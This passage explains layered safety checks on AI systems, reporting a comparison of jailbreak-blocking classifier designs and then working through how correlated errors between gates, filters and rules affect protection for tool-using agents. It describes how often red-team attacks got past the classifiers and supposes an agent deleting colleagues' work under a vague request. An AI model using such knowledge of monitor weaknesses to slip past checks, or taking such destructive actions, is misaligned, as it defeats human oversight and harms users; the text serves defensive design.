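Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer in light of the prompt. In the previous design, the answer was checked without the prompt. The table compares the exchange classifier with a recent version of the two-classifier design and with two successors that use less compute. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

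| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, both reading both | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The vulnerability rate halved when one classifier read both sides of the exchange, and refusals fell as well. With only two vulnerabilities found, the improvement in that row could be due to chance. The three later systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which makes a real improvement more likely. The exchange classifier also differed from the old system in using a larger model to check answers.

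By the correlation formula, sharing an input is worthwhile only if it makes the filter much more accurate, because it also makes the filter's errors more correlated with the gate's. With independent errors, the gate that misses 30% and the filter that misses 20% together miss 6%. If giving the filter the user's request creates a correlation of 0.3 and cuts the filter's misses to 10%, the pair misses about 7.1%, slightly more than before. If the request cuts the filter's misses to 5% at the same correlation, the pair misses 4.5%.

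For tool-using agents, the filter often needs the user's original request, because it can't otherwise determine whether "clean up old branches" covers a deletion. It should therefore receive that request, but not the gate's verdict or the planner's arguments.

### Choosing an arrangement

Whether one objection is enough to block an action should depend on how much harm a miss would do. In the example above, adding a gate was worthwhile only if a harmful action was worse than about 20 false blocks, or 58 with correlated misses. Restoring a local branch from a backup may take two minutes, so avoiding that doesn't justify 20 interruptions, but avoiding the loss of the only copy of a colleague's work probably does.

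The pre-planning gate's contribution depends on how much of the plan the request determines. "Delete the branch test-4 on my laptop" leaves little open, so the gate can judge the task, and a simple rule can check the final command against the named branch. For "clean up old branches", approving the task adds almost nothing, and the gate is more useful if it withholds rights or asks a question.

| | The request names the target | The request leaves the target open |
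|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, low stakes | One cheap check, or none | A filter that blocks only when two stages agree |
| Hard to undo or high stakes | A gate on the task and a rule on the command, either of which can block | A gate that withholds the dangerous right until the user names the target, then a rule and a model on the command, any of which can block |

When any of several checks can block an action, at least one should be a fixed rule or a permission the AI lacks, because a second model may add only a third of the protection of an independent layer. The designer then has to run all the checks on the same harmful cases and count the cases that every check misses. If there are none in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 52 cases, that is almost 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases, with none missed by every check.
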